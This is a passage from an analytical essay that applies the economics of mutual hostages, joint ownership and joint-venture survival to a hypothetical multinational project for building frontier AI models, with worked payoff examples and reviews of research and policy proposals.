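The distinction matters for the size of hostages, because large stakes keep partners together, while unequal stakes affect how they divide the gains. Suppose that two members face the temptations in the table above. If each has sunk only 3 into the project, both will leave, even though their stakes are equal. If one has sunk 20 and the other 7, both will stay, but the partner that has sunk 7 can press for better terms. The more exposed member would get only 5 (25 minus 20) by leaving a loyal partner, so its share could fall from 20 to just above 5 before it left. The other member's share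 could fall only to 18.

Gulati and Sytch studied how two major American car makers bought from their suppliers, and found that greater joint dependence improved the relationship's performance for the manufacturer. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the power that one side gains from being less dependent. Gulati and Sytch proposed that deep dependence on both sides works through joint work, trust, and fuller exchange of information. However, they measured performance from the car maker's side, so a relationship could score well partly because the supplier had no other buyers and accepted low prices.

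In discussing reciprocity, Williamson quotes the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that people recognise a duty most readily when they have agreed to it voluntarily, when what each side does is roughly equal in value, and when the roles could be reversed. Oil companies come close to meeting these conditions, since each is a supplier in one region and a customer in another. The imaginary project falls short of them because the host state will never be the one with the chips, which may make the chip state's complaints harder for it to understand.

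Exposure also shifts after the partners sign. If one of two oil companies is running its refinery near full capacity while the other has plenty of spare capacity, the second loses much more when the swap ends. Williamson suggests this may explain why Imperial told Shell during a renegotiation that it was not satisfied with Shell's investment in the Maritimes. Shell thought it had already contributed, because it had invested in Montreal and, through the swap, in the Maritimes.

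Partners can restore the balance in several ways. The less exposed partner can sink more into the relationship, as Imperial wanted Shell to do. The more exposed partner can choose more standard equipment, or build up something outside the partnership that the other will come to need. If it only reduces its own exposure, it also lowers joint dependence, and may do so until it has little reason to stay.

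### How long joint ventures last

Joint ventures, in which two or more firms pool resources in a separate company, resemble a joint AI project more closely than supply contracts do. Kogut (1989), in *The Stability of Joint Ventures*, tested whether reciprocity between partners helps a venture survive. He studied 92 manufacturing ventures in the United States, using industry data and a questionnaire. About half had ended by the sixth year.

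Kogut analysed the ventures with a hazard model, which estimates how the characteristics of ventures still running in a given year change the chance that they will end in that year. He separated ventures that the partners dissolved from those that one of them, or an outsider, bought. In *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, an article for managers in Chief Executive, he reported that a primary factor in dissolution was whether the partners had other business agreements with each other. Ventures were more stable when breaking one up would have damaged the partners' other dealings, and he likened these dealings to mutual hostages.

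This is probably the most direct evidence that hostages hold joint ventures together, but it has another plausible explanation. Firms choose their partners, and they tend to sign a second agreement with a partner who behaved well under the first. Such pairs might have stayed together even without hostages. Kogut describes the more stable partners as those with a history of partnership, which is consistent with either explanation. Telling them apart would require ventures whose partners had acquired their other ties more or less by accident.

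Acquisition, by contrast, was more likely in industries with few competitors and in those that grew unexpectedly. Chief Executive describes a power-generation venture between Westinghouse and the Swedish-Swiss engineering group ABB. The contract gave ABB the right to buy the venture and Westinghouse the right to sell it, so the venture was probably a way for Westinghouse to leave the business gradually. A partner's departure is therefore not always a breach, and the members of a joint AI project could similarly agree in advance on how a member may leave and at what price.

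In Chief Executive, Kogut also advises managers to assume that technology will leak from a joint venture. If they can name a price for it, they should sell it to the venture as part of their contribution, and if it is priceless, they should not share it. A joint AI project could follow this advice for a member's older methods, but not for the finished model, which is what the members joined to get.

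He also advises partners to take their returns mainly as dividends, because a partner that earns royalties or sells to the venture at a high price will judge the venture's success differently from the other partners. A host state that earned most of its money by selling electricity to the project would have little reason to care whether the model was good, and the value it got from staying would not depend on the project's success.

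Competition between the partners counteracts these ties. In *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, Park and Russo (1996) applied a similar method to joint ventures in the electronics industry and found that a venture was significantly less likely to survive if its partners competed with each other outside it. This is probably because a competitor has more use for whatever it can take with it when it leaves, so its exit value is higher. Nearly all members of a joint AI project would be in this position, since any state or company able to contribute much would probably have its own AI programme.

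Park and Russo also found that the failure rate peaked in the middle of a venture's life. Partners may need a few years to learn what they came for, and those who want to leave then do so. But the same pattern would appear if badly matched ventures took a few years to collapse. Either way, a few quiet early years are weak evidence that a venture will last.

These findings may not extend to projects with many members. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal (2006), in *Direct Competition, Number of Partners and the Longevity of Stakes*, argue that adding partners makes firms keep their stakes longer only if all the partners compete with each other, especially when the venture also markets what it makes. They expect extra partners to make firms give up their stakes sooner if only some of the partners are competitors. The imaginary project has this mix, because the chip state and the research state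 are rivals in AI while the host state mostly wants the income and the jobs.

### What partners say about each other's pledges

Survival data show whether a partnership lasted, but not whether the partners felt secure in it. Anderson and Weitz (1992), in *The Use of Pledges to Build and Sustain Commitment in Distribution Channels*, surveyed both sides of 378 pairs of manufacturers and industrial distributors. They counted as pledges both contractual terms and investments useful only in that relationship, such as training a sales force on one manufacturer's machines.

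Each firm's commitment to a relationship may depend on how committed it believes its partner to be, so Anderson and Weitz estimated the equations for both sides together. They found that relationship-specific investments strongly affected both partners' commitment, and that each side was more committed when it saw the other as committed.

The second result suggests that members should make their stakes easy for the others to see. A government that has spent billions adapting its grid to the project is bound by the expense, but its partners will not feel safer unless they know about it.

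In such a survey, the influence could run the other way, since firms that already feel committed may invest more, or may remember investing more. The survey also measures commitment as an attitude, which may not survive a large temptation. Hostages are supposed to prevent opportunism, in which a partner cheats or exploits the other when it can. Wathne and Heide (2000) point out that few studies measure opportunism itself. Firms also have obvious reasons not to report their own opportunism.

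### Commitments that nobody returns

In *Unilateral Commitments and the Importance of Process in Alliances*, Gulati, Khanna and Nohria (1994) found in their fieldwork that a commitment by one partner alone could be vital to an alliance's success. This seems to contradict the result above, in which a state that posted a hostage alone ended up with 2.

Gulati and colleagues deny that every alliance is a prisoner's dilemma. Managers who assume that theirs is one expect their partner to take advantage of them, so they hold back, and so does the partner. Gulati and colleagues think this is part of the reason so many alliances fail, and they cite studies with failure rates as high as 80 per cent. However, such figures usually count a venture that one partner buys as a failure, and Kogut's evidence suggests that many of these purchases are not failures.

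The imaginary project illustrates their point. Halfway through training, a member that leaves gets 8, whatever its partner does. A member that stays gets 20 if its partner also stays and 2 if its partner leaves. Neither wants to leave a partner that stays, since 20 is much better than 8, but each might still leave if it fears the other is about to.

Suppose the research state posts a hostage worth 7 and the chip state posts nothing. Leaving would bring the research state only 1, so it will stay whatever the chip state does. The chip state can see this and stays too, because staying brings it 20 and leaving brings it 8. One hostage protects both sides because each side's only reason to leave was fear that the other would.

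An observer would find it hard to tell which kind of game two partners are in, and the partners may not know either. The game can also change. When training ends and leaving with the weights becomes worth 25, the project turns into a prisoner's dilemma, and a member that has made a one-sided commitment is exposed. Members can foresee this at the halfway stage, and one that expects the project to break up at the end will not count on getting 20. One-sided gestures can therefore help a project through its early years only if the members have already settled how they will exchange hostages at the end. Gulati and colleagues also stress that an alliance may need different management as it develops.

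A member that commits first also exposes itself to hold-up. It can learn about its partner from the response to a small pledge, and a state that responded by raising its price would be a poor choice for anything larger.

### Courts in the background

Nearly all of this evidence comes from firms in countries with working courts, which Williamson regards as a last resort against the worst abuses. Imperial could press Shell for better terms, but it could not have seized Shell's Montreal refinery. Hostages between firms only have to deter misconduct that courts would miss or be too slow to stop, so hostages that were large enough for firms may be much too small for states.

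Oil contracts between companies and governments provide a test in which one party is sovereign. Once a company has drilled its wells, the government can hold it up by renegotiating the tax terms. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *I'll pay you later*, show in theory how a company can protect itself where courts are of little help. It delays part of its investment, production and tax payments so that the government always has more to gain from the later years of the deal, which strengthens the company's threat to leave. Using proprietary data on the oil and gas industry, they found these delays in contracts between the major oil companies and oil-rich countries with weak institutions.

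The companies in these deals keep S in the stay condition high for as long as possible, rather than adding K by asking the government for a hostage. The chip state could do the same by shipping its chips in yearly batches, so that a host government that seized one batch would not receive the rest. This would slow the training, and after the last shipment the chip state would have nothing left to withhold.

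## Joint ownership as a mutual hostage

Joint ownership gives each owner a veto over the use of the asset, and unlike chips held back for later shipment, the veto doesn't run out. If the owners fall out, the asset stands idle until they agree on who gets it, so each loses something by breaking up. Blonski and Herbold (2024), in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, give the example of people who inherit a house together. A sole owner could use or sell the house, but the heirs can do neither until they agree.

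Partners in law or architecture firms typically own the firm's main assets jointly, including its name and client lists. Partners in joint ventures tend to share decision rights and research results but keep their own buildings and machines.

One advantage of joint ownership over a deposit is that the loss occurs without anyone first having to decide who broke the promise. But the honest partner loses as much as the cheat, and an honest quarrel does as much damage as a betrayal. Each owner can also hold up the project by refusing consent until it gets better terms, and adding owners adds to this risk. Joint ownership therefore protects better against a partner leaving than against hold-up. It also needs some way to enforce each owner's veto. A court can stop one heir from selling a jointly inherited house, but it could not stop a host government from running a jointly owned data centre on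 its own territory without the other owners' consent.

### The case against it in a single round

The modern theory of ownership comes largely from Hart and Moore's *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) and related work. It assumes that partners can agree in writing on who owns an asset, but not on how much each will invest in the relationship. Once they have invested, they bargain over the proceeds, and a partner that could do well elsewhere gets more. Joint ownership usually performs badly in this theory. As *Fairness and the Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights* (Fehr, Kremhelmer and Schmidt, 2005) summarises, joint owners have as little as possible to fall back on, and giving the whole asset to one of them would strengthen that partner's incentive to invest without weakening the other's.

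Blonski and Herbold illustrate this with two partners and one asset. One partner, the investor, chooses what to do, and the other, who could earn nothing elsewhere, decides only whether to stay. Each receives what it could earn elsewhere plus half of the remaining output, and the investor bears the cost of its choice.

| Investor's choice | Cost | Output | Surplus | Investor's earnings elsewhere (joint / sole owner) | Payoffs under joint ownership (investor, partner) | Payoffs if the investor is sole owner |
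|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low investment | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 / 0 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Medium investment | 6 | 22 | 16 | 2 / 8 | 6, 10 | 9, 7 |
| High investment | 9 | 26 | 17 | 2 / 8 | 5, 12 | 8, 9 |
| Rent-seeking | 3 | 14 | 11 | 4 / 12 | 6, 5 | 10, 1 |

Suppose at first that rent-seeking is impossible. High investment is best for the pair, but the extra effort is useful only with this partner, so it adds nothing to what the investor could earn elsewhere. If he owns the asset, he could earn 8 elsewhere after medium investment. He therefore gets 8 plus half of the remaining 14, minus his cost of 6, which makes 9. He chooses medium investment because low would bring him only 7 and high only 8. Under joint ownership he could earn only 2 elsewhere, so medium investment brings him 2 plus half of the remaining 20, minus 6, which makes 6. He then chooses low investment, which brings him 7. The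 pair's surplus is 14 under joint ownership, compared with 16 if he is the sole owner.

### Worst in one round, best over many

Halonen-Akatwijuka (2002), in *Reputation And The Allocation Of Ownership*, argues that when partners work together repeatedly, the ownership structure that is worst in a single round can be a good choice, because it leaves them worst off if cooperation ends. But it also makes cheating most tempting, because what is best for each partner alone is further from what is best for both.

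Let G be the partners' combined gain from cheating once, and V their combined loss in each later round, when they still deal with each other but no longer cooperate. If they value each round at a fraction δ of the one before, the later losses are worth δV/(1 − δ) today. Cooperation can last if these losses are at least G, or equivalently if δ is at least G/(G + V). A structure with a lower threshold can sustain cooperation between less patient partners.

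Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly the cost of investing rises. In the next example, one partner's full investment adds 100 to output and is the best choice for the pair. He keeps half of that 100 under joint ownership and, by assumption, three quarters as sole owner.

| Cost of investing rises with | Ownership | Gain from cheating once (G) | Loss in each later round (V) | Patience needed (δ) |
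|---|---|---|---|---|
| its cube | Joint | 6.9 | 7.7 | 0.47 |
| its cube | Sole | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.49 |
| its power of 1.5 | Joint | 20.8 | 16.7 | 0.56 |
| its power of 1.5 | Sole | 5.7 | 5.2 | 0.52 |

Partners need less patience to cooperate under joint ownership than under sole ownership when the cost of investment rises steeply, and more when it rises gently. Blonski and Spagnolo (2002), in *Relational Contracts and Property Rights*, show that the switch in Halonen-Akatwijuka's model comes when the cost rises with the square of the investment, where ownership makes no difference. When costs rise steeply, partners invest nearly the right amount even without cooperating, so they have little to lose from a breakdown, and making it more painful helps sustain cooperation. But the differences in this example are small, and partners who barely care about the future will cheat under either structure.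 Halonen-Akatwijuka, writing as Halonen (1995), had already reported in *Reputation and allocation of ownership* that very elastic investment costs lead to partnership and "a hostage type solution".

The threat weakens if the partners can renegotiate after a breakdown, because both would gain by giving the asset to whichever of them can use it better. If they can do so at no cost, joint ownership punishes nobody. Halonen-Akatwijuka found that allowing such a deal softens the punishment, though joint ownership remains the best choice in a wide range of cases. Blonski and Spagnolo suggest that the partners agree at the outset to let a partner who cheats resume cooperation by paying the victim up to everything the cheat would gain from it. The victim could not do better by renegotiating, so the threat keeps its force. This works only if the cheat still wants to cooperate, and a research state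 that has left with the finished model may not.

### An investment that pays only outside the partnership

Rent-seeking, the last row of the first table, costs the investor 3 and adds nothing to joint output, but it raises what he could earn elsewhere. In a joint AI project, the research state might have its engineers spend time making the model run well on its own chips at home, which would do nothing for the others but improve its bargaining position.

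If the investor owns the asset, rent-seeking brings him 10, which is 12 plus half of the remaining 2, minus 3. This is his best choice, and it cuts the surplus to 11. Under joint ownership, rent-seeking would bring him only 6 because he can't take the asset with him, so he chooses low investment and the surplus stays at 14. Joint ownership is now better even in a single round. Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of firm scope*, note more generally that taking assets away from someone can improve their incentives by discouraging rent-seeking.

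Rent-seeking also reverses Halonen-Akatwijuka's result over many rounds. When the partners cooperate, they make 17. If they stop cooperating but go on trading, they make 11 under sole ownership and 14 under joint ownership, so they lose 6 or 3 respectively. Cheating gains the investor 2 in either case (10 instead of 8, or 7 instead of 5). The thresholds for cooperation are therefore 2/(2+6) = 0.25 under sole ownership and 2/(2+3) = 0.4 under joint ownership. The worst structure in one round is still the best over many, but that structure is now sole ownership.

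Blonski and Herbold disagree with the assumption that partners who have fallen out go on trading. In their model, the partners separate and find new ones. With the asset to himself, the investor then makes 12 minus 3, or 9, per round. Separation costs the pair 17 minus 9, or 8, per round under either ownership structure, because joint owners can also agree to let him have the asset. But joint owners first have to haggle over it, which adds a one-time cost, z. For patient partners in the example, this extra cost of separation is the only advantage of joint ownership over sole ownership.

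If haggling were free, separation would be equally bad under both structures, and the better structure would be the one that made cheating less tempting. If haggling is very expensive, the partners won't haggle. The investor would then make only 4 − 3 = 1 per round without the asset, 8 less than with it. With δ at 0.9, that loss is worth 72 today, so the partners will haggle if z is below 72 and leave the asset idle if z is higher. The jointly owned asset therefore acts as a hostage worth z, up to 72.

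Some assets are likely to stay idle after the partners split up, whatever the legal fees. Blonski and Herbold call an asset toxic if neither former partner will give up control of it for a reasonable price, and each either wants it badly or can't bear the other to have it. A data centre that can train leading AI models and belongs jointly to two rival states would probably be toxic in this sense.

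Blonski and Herbold prove that joint ownership gives sufficiently patient partners the strongest reason to cooperate if obstacles would keep the asset from going where it is most valuable. Less patient partners may do better if each owns some of the assets separately. In a version of the model where an employer can't see a worker's effort, joint ownership does at least as well as ownership by the employer alone, partly because the employer can no longer "take the output and run". They leave open how well joint owners withstand outside shocks.

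They also point to Brexit, where there were so many issues to settle that haggling was very costly, and suggest that ever closer union discourages departure by making it more painful. But Britain still left, and the cost of haggling is a poor deterrent if the people who decide to leave underestimate it or expect others to bear it.

### Ownership in the laboratory

Fehr and colleagues tested ownership structures on students at the University of Munich. In each pair, players A and B each chose an investment from 1 to 10. Every unit cost the investor 12 tokens and added 22 to the pair's revenue, so their joint profit could be at most 200 tokens. B chose first, and A saw B's choice before making her own.

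Joint owners split the revenue equally, so a unit of investment that cost 12 returned 11 to its investor, and a selfish player would invest the minimum. A sole owner kept all the revenue and paid the other player a fixed sum, so a selfish owner would invest 10 and the other player 1. Two selfish players would make 110 together under sole ownership but only 20 under joint ownership.

The players settled ownership before investing. In one treatment they started as joint owners, and A could offer to sell her half to B, but both got nothing if B refused. In another, A started as sole owner and could either hire B for a wage or give him half. Players met a new anonymous partner in each of ten rounds, so they couldn't build a reputation.

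| Starting point | Pairings | A chose joint ownership | Average investment under joint ownership (B, A) | Average income if A chose joint ownership (A, B) | Average income if A chose otherwise (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ownership | 470 | 64% | 7.7, 6.7 | 77.5, 66.4 | 67.9, 12.8 |
| A as sole owner | 230 | 81% | 8.9, 6.5 | 91.4, 62.9 | 55.0, 44.5 |

Joint ownership was more productive from both starting points, contrary to the prediction for selfish players. A's investment rose by about 0.9 for each extra unit B invested, so a unit that cost B 12 brought him nearly 21. When A sold her half, she invested only 1.9 on average.

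Fehr and colleagues attribute the results to a mixture of fair-minded and selfish people. Under joint ownership, A and B earn the same income if A matches B's investment, so a fair-minded A has a reason to match it. Enough players did so to make it worthwhile for B to invest first. However, when the players had started as joint owners and A had kept her half, she still invested the minimum in 28 per cent of cases. A similar rate of betrayal would be alarming in a joint project to build a leading AI model.

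In a control treatment, a refused offer left the players as joint owners instead of ending the round. After such a refusal, A invested 3.9 on average, compared with 6.1 when she had not tried to sell. Perhaps more selfish players were more likely to try to sell, or perhaps the refusal harmed the relationship. Members of a joint project should probably be wary of a partner that has tried to sell its share and failed.

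These experiments support sharing the proceeds, but they don't test joint ownership as a hostage. The players met only once, and afterwards they had no asset to fight over and no way to veto each other's use of one.

### Assets that each owner can use alone

Joint ownership is possible only if owners can stop one another from using the asset. Under the alternative, common ownership, they can exclude outsiders but not one another. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Pafilis (2020) study this arrangement in *Common Ownership of Public Goods*, with irrigation canals and grazing land as their main examples.

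Suppose the research state and the host state both work on improving a model. A unit of improvement is worth 6 to the research state and 2 to the host, whichever of them produces it, and producing y units costs a state y². A unit is worth 8 to the two states together, so their combined payoff is highest when each produces 4 units.

Under joint ownership, neither party can use the improvements without the other's consent, so they split the value equally. Each gets 4 per unit and produces 2 units. Under common ownership, each can use the improvements without the other's consent, so they have nothing to bargain over. The research state considers only its own gain of 6 per unit and produces 3 units, while the host produces 1. Total output is 4 units either way, but it costs 10 under common ownership and 8 under joint ownership, because the work is cheaper when they share it evenly. The surplus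 is 24 under joint ownership and 22 under common ownership, compared with 32 if they cooperate fully.

When the partners work together over many rounds, the combined gain from cheating is 8 under joint ownership and 10 under common ownership. The loss from a breakdown equals the gain from cheating in each case, so the partners need the same patience under both (δ = 0.5). Common ownership does better if costs rise more steeply than in this example, provided that the partners are patient, value the asset differently enough, and can punish each other only mildly. Joint ownership does better if costs rise less steeply, or if a partner can punish cheating by stopping work altogether.

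These conditions fit irrigation well. Farmers in one Philippine community gave an average of 37 days' work each in 1980 to maintain their dam. A farmer who stopped repairing a canal to punish a neighbour would lose his own water, so communities fine people who miss work instead. Research partners, however, can easily delay a project, and Halonen-Akatwijuka and Pafilis think it reasonable that the partners' costs rise less steeply because partners learn as they go. They therefore present research ventures between competitors as a leading case for joint ownership.

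### When the weights have been copied

Joint ownership can be a large hostage while the only copy of the weights sits at a site where every member must consent to its use. In the earlier example, the veto would lower the research state's exit value from 25 to 8, though a reduction of 5 would be enough to keep the state in the project. Once the state has a copy and enough chips at home, the veto no longer affects its exit value, and K falls to zero. If every member has a copy, the model is in practice under common ownership, whatever the agreement calls it.

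A copied model is also harder to govern than a pasture. Villagers can keep strangers' cattle off their land, but any member with a copy of the weights can give it to an outsider. Villagers also need one another's labour every year, whereas a member can keep using a copied model without the others, though it gradually becomes outdated.

In *Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights in Dynamic R&D Alliances*, Rosenkranz and Schmitz study partners deciding whether to disclose know-how that they can't conceal again, and describe situations in which the best ownership structure changes over time. According to Halonen-Akatwijuka and Pafilis, joint ownership in this model encourages partners to disclose what they know, while common ownership encourages them to invest. This is an argument for giving members of an AI project a veto while they pool their methods. But replacing the veto with common ownership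 when training ends would remove it just as leaving with the weights becomes most attractive.

The members could delay this by dividing the weights or their keys so that no member has a usable copy. They could also keep joint ownership of things that are hard to copy, such as the site, and rely on each member's wish to help train the next model. Suppose each new model is another round with the same payoffs. A member that leaves gets 25 instead of 20 once, and 8 instead of 20 in each later round, so it stays if δ is at least 5/17, or about 0.29, a condition that even fairly impatient members would meet.

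The result depends heavily on the payoff of 8, which assumes that a member that leaves has no advantage in starting work on the next model. If the copied weights helped it build a successor alone and make 18 in each later round, δ would have to be at least 5/7, or about 0.71. If it could make 20 or more, as it might after a private advance, it would leave however patient it was.

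## Splitting chips, energy, data and talent so that nobody gains by leaving

A copy of the weights is of little use to a member that lacks the chips, sites, data and people needed to run the model and build its successor. When planning the project, the members can therefore divide these resources so that none of them has all four.

The design succeeds if leaving is never worth more to a member than staying, whether it leaves alone or with an ally. The ally can be another member or an outsider, such as a foreign government that offers one member cheap chips. When several members might leave together, their combined value matters, because a member that gains a lot from leaving can compensate one that loses. A group stays if the combined value of staying is at least what the group could make on its own, minus the hostages it would forfeit. The "core" is game theorists' term for the set of divisions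 that no group can beat by leaving.

### Six inputs compared

An input can hold a project together in two ways. If its owner would have to leave it behind, it is a hostage that discourages the owner from leaving. If its owner can stop supplying it, the other members would gain less by leaving. Chips already installed abroad work in the first way, and next year's chips, which the owner has not yet delivered, work in the second.

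| Input | Moving or copying it | Replacing it | Disabling it | Who gains by seizing it | Value outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Can go home if the host allows it; cannot be copied | Slow, because few firms make them | Possible in principle, but unproven | The host | High, with a market price |
| Power and sites | Fixed in place | Takes a year or more | Easy for the host, which controls the grid | The host already has them | Low, unless another tenant wants them |
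| Data | Copying costs almost nothing | Easy for public text, expensive for expert-labelled data | Impossible once others have a copy | Any member that trains models | High only while others lack it |
| Researchers | Leave when they choose | Slow | Not applicable | Nobody, since forced research is rarely good | High, and rivals bid for them |
| Weights | Copying costs almost nothing | Takes another training run | Possible only while nobody has a full copy | Any state with enough chips | High until a better model appears |
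| Methods | Travel with the researchers | Rivals may rediscover them | Impossible | Whoever hires the researchers | High while secret |

Chips are the easiest input to use as a hostage. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews the argument that computing power is unusually easy to govern because outsiders can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because a few firms control its production. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chips with the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group monitors. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

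A member that forfeits its chips will struggle to replace them. But the host could use them too, so it might contrive a breach to keep them. A lock that stopped seized chips from working would remove that temptation, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), hardware-enabled enforcement does not yet exist in a form that governments could rely on. For now, the chip owner's better protection is that chips become outdated and the host will want the next generation.

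The host controls the site, so the risk is that it will seize what is there. Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Denying the Temptation to GRAB*, study governments that take over foreign companies' oil fields and mines, as Mexico did in 1938. They assume that seizure becomes more likely as profits rise, because the government's gain grows with the profits while the harm to its reputation grows more slowly. Taking $200 million frightens investors more than taking $100 million, but hardly twice as much. The gain also depends on how well the government could run the asset without its owner, and in their model the government gets only a fraction of the profit.

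The members of an AI project can influence the size of that fraction. If the host has good engineers, the training recipes and a supplier of new chips, it could run a seized data centre nearly as well as the project did. Without them, it would have only ageing processors. Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser mention that a large company may be able to put its refineries in safer countries than its wells. Similarly, the project could keep its training recipes and finished weights away from the data centre.

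Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser also show that uncertain profits increase the expected loss from seizure. Suppose a site is certain to be worth 100 and has a 30 per cent chance of being seized, so its owners' expected loss is 30. Now suppose it is equally likely to be worth 50, with a 10 per cent chance of seizure, or 150, with a 50 per cent chance. The average value and the average chance of seizure are the same, but the expected loss is 40, because seizure is more likely when the site is worth more. They expect investors to respond by choosing safer ventures, even if these are less profitable on average. The returns to AI research are very uncertain, so members that distrust the host may keep their most promising experiments at home.

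Data makes a poor hostage once a partner has a copy, but the state supplying the data can avoid sharing it by using federated learning. Each participant trains the shared model on its own machines with its own data, and sends the others only the resulting changes to the model. The state supplying the data can then refuse to take part in the next training run, although it cannot withdraw what the current model has learned.

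Seizing researchers would achieve little, but rivals can hire them. The Star's *Amid global fusion energy race, Europe's top nuclear minds are betting on* (2025) describes how a Chinese fusion reactor, due for completion in 2027, is attracting scientists frustrated by slow progress elsewhere. If the research state left the project, some of its researchers might similarly stay for the better machines. The prospect of losing them would act as a hostage, but nobody could know in advance how large the loss would be, because it depends on each researcher's choice.

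Belfield describes two ways to share finished weights. The project can keep them in one place and let users in every member state query the model, or it can transfer them securely to licensed organisations in each country. He compares the second arrangement to an enrichment plant that ships fuel to nuclear power stations under international inspection. Local copies can be quicker and more efficient to use, but each one raises its holder's exit value. With central access, every member except the host state loses the model when it leaves, so the host's partners have the most reason to ask it for a hostage. Publishing the weights would remove any reason to steal them, but it would also let members leave without losing access to the model.

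### Three members, two designs

Suppose member A supplies chips, member B supplies sites and power, and member C supplies data and researchers. The members can either put everything in A's territory or split the inputs so that each member depends on the other two. The numbers below are invented.

| Design | A | B | C | A and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hosts everything: value of staying | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
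| A hosts everything: value of leaving | 130 | 20 | 30 | 160 or more |
| Inputs split: value of staying | 90 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Inputs split: value of leaving | 40 | 30 | 35 | 200 |
| Inputs split, each member posts a hostage of 20: value of leaving | 20 | 10 | 15 | 160 |

If A hosts everything, the project reaches its maximum total value of 300. But A can leave and keep what the others have put in, including B's equipment and C's data, so leaving is worth 130 to A. A hostage worth 30 to A would reduce this to 100, and A would stay. If C's researchers were willing to go with A, the hostage might have to be larger.

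This hostage stops A from leaving, but not from demanding better terms. B would have only 20 outside the project and C only 30, so A could reduce their shares almost to those levels and take nearly 150 more for itself. The members could agree that A forfeits its hostage if it exploits its partners in this way, but they would find it hard to tell exploitation from an honest request to renegotiate.

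If they split the inputs instead, each member's share falls to 90, for a total of 270, because the work is slower and more expensive. A still has its chips but has nowhere ready to install them, B has a site with nothing to run, and C has researchers without machines. None of them gains by leaving on its own. Every member is also exposed to hold-up by the others, but to a similar degree, since the gaps between staying and leaving are 50, 60 and 55. B and C may well prefer a defensible share of 90 to a share of 100 that they cannot defend.

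However, A and C together have chips, data and researchers, and could find another site. They would get 200 by leaving and 180 by staying, so each could have 100 instead of 90. B would be left with 30. If each member has posted a hostage that it values at 20, A and C would lose 40 between them, so they would get only 160 by leaving. Hostages of 10 each would be just enough, so hostages of 20 leave some room for error.

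These hostages work only if B or an outside custodian holds them. If A and C held each other's hostages, they would return them when they left together.

B could also keep its partners by accepting a smaller share. If B took 70, A and C could have 100 each and would have no reason to leave. B would be much better off than with 30, but A and C would have extracted 20 from it by threatening to go, and might try again. A smaller share for B would not be enough if any two of the three members could make 200 by leaving. Every pair would then need at least 200 to stay. The three pairs' shares would add up to at least 600, which counts each member twice, so the project would have to be worth at least 300. Because it is worth only 270, no division of the proceeds would keep everyone in, and the members would have to post hostages or find some other penalty for leaving.

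A project with three members has six smaller groups to check, counting single members, while one with ten has 1,022. With that many, the designers would have to concentrate on the groups that combine chips, power, data and people. They could ensure that no smaller group has all four, but every member would then be indispensable and able to hold up the rest. If two members supplied the same input, neither could hold up the project, but the other members could leave with one of them and do without the other.

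Being able to leave together can also protect weaker members. Belfield proposes a project led by the United States, with its computing clusters on American territory and the American government as the main decision-maker. Allies would be consulted and could withdraw, but an ally that left alone would have little to fall back on, much like B or C when A hosts everything. He suggests that together they could combine the Dutch and East Asian chip supply chain with British and Canadian researchers and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He thinks this second-best option might give allies some leverage over the United States, although those in East Asia rely on American protection against China. In the first design, if B and C could make 90 by leaving together, A could not push their combined share below 90, rather than being able to push it down to 50.

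### A blueprint for middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes a joint project for "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable AI resources but not enough to keep up with the United States and China on their own. It estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. It projects that the chips and other equipment for a leading cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that a single leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion.

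The members would pool computing capacity, some of which already exists or is planned. Abecassis and colleagues point to a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips and to five planned European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each. They also suggest sharing the cost of cleaning and labelling data, since most of the text used to train leading models is already public. They think researchers could be persuaded to come home, because 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

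They suggest a "semi-distributed" structure with fewer core facilities than member states, so that enough good researchers work in the same place. Members could contribute money, machines, data or people, and receive licences to the resulting models in proportion to their contributions. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading AI laboratories protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, so the agreement would have to cover jointly developed secrets as well as patents.

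They do not discuss how a member could leave, what it could take with it, or what would happen to its licence. They do argue that the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because even a project that fell short of the leading models would leave its members with datasets, infrastructure and trained people. If AI progress stalled, the infrastructure would still serve national priorities. This would reassure a finance minister deciding whether to join, because contributions that are useful outside the project leave a member less exposed to hold-up by its partners. They also increase the value of what every member would have if it left.

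Europe already shares supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, it coordinates national centres through an EU-level body and has offered capacity for AI training since its rules changed in 2024. If the members of an AI project contributed capacity in this way, each would keep its machines on its own territory, so it would be hard for the others to hold those machines hostage.

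Abecassis and colleagues describe alternatives to joining that would also be open to a member that left. A country could buy access to American models, adopt openly released ones or support a national company. Abecassis and colleagues consider all of these inferior, partly because foreign suppliers can cut off access. They also estimate that open models are three to more than six months behind the best closed ones. But a member deciding whether to leave would also count the money it would save.

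The project would also depend on chips sold by American companies, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge. The American government could therefore hold up the whole project or offer one member better access to chips in return for leaving. The hostages that members gave one another would deter a member from accepting only if they outweighed the offer, and the American government would have little reason to care if a member forfeited one.

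Licences can reduce the value of leaving. If a member's licence ended when it left and the weights stayed at the core facilities, the member would lose access to the model as well as its influence over the next one. The licence would act as a hostage that the member did not have to hand over in advance, and it would become more valuable as the project succeeded.

### ITER and the members' own industries

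Abecassis and colleagues cite ITER as a precedent for their project. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building this fusion reactor together in southern France. ITER is the clearest example of a costly joint project in which governments contribute parts instead of money, but its designers had a quite different aim from deterring members from leaving.

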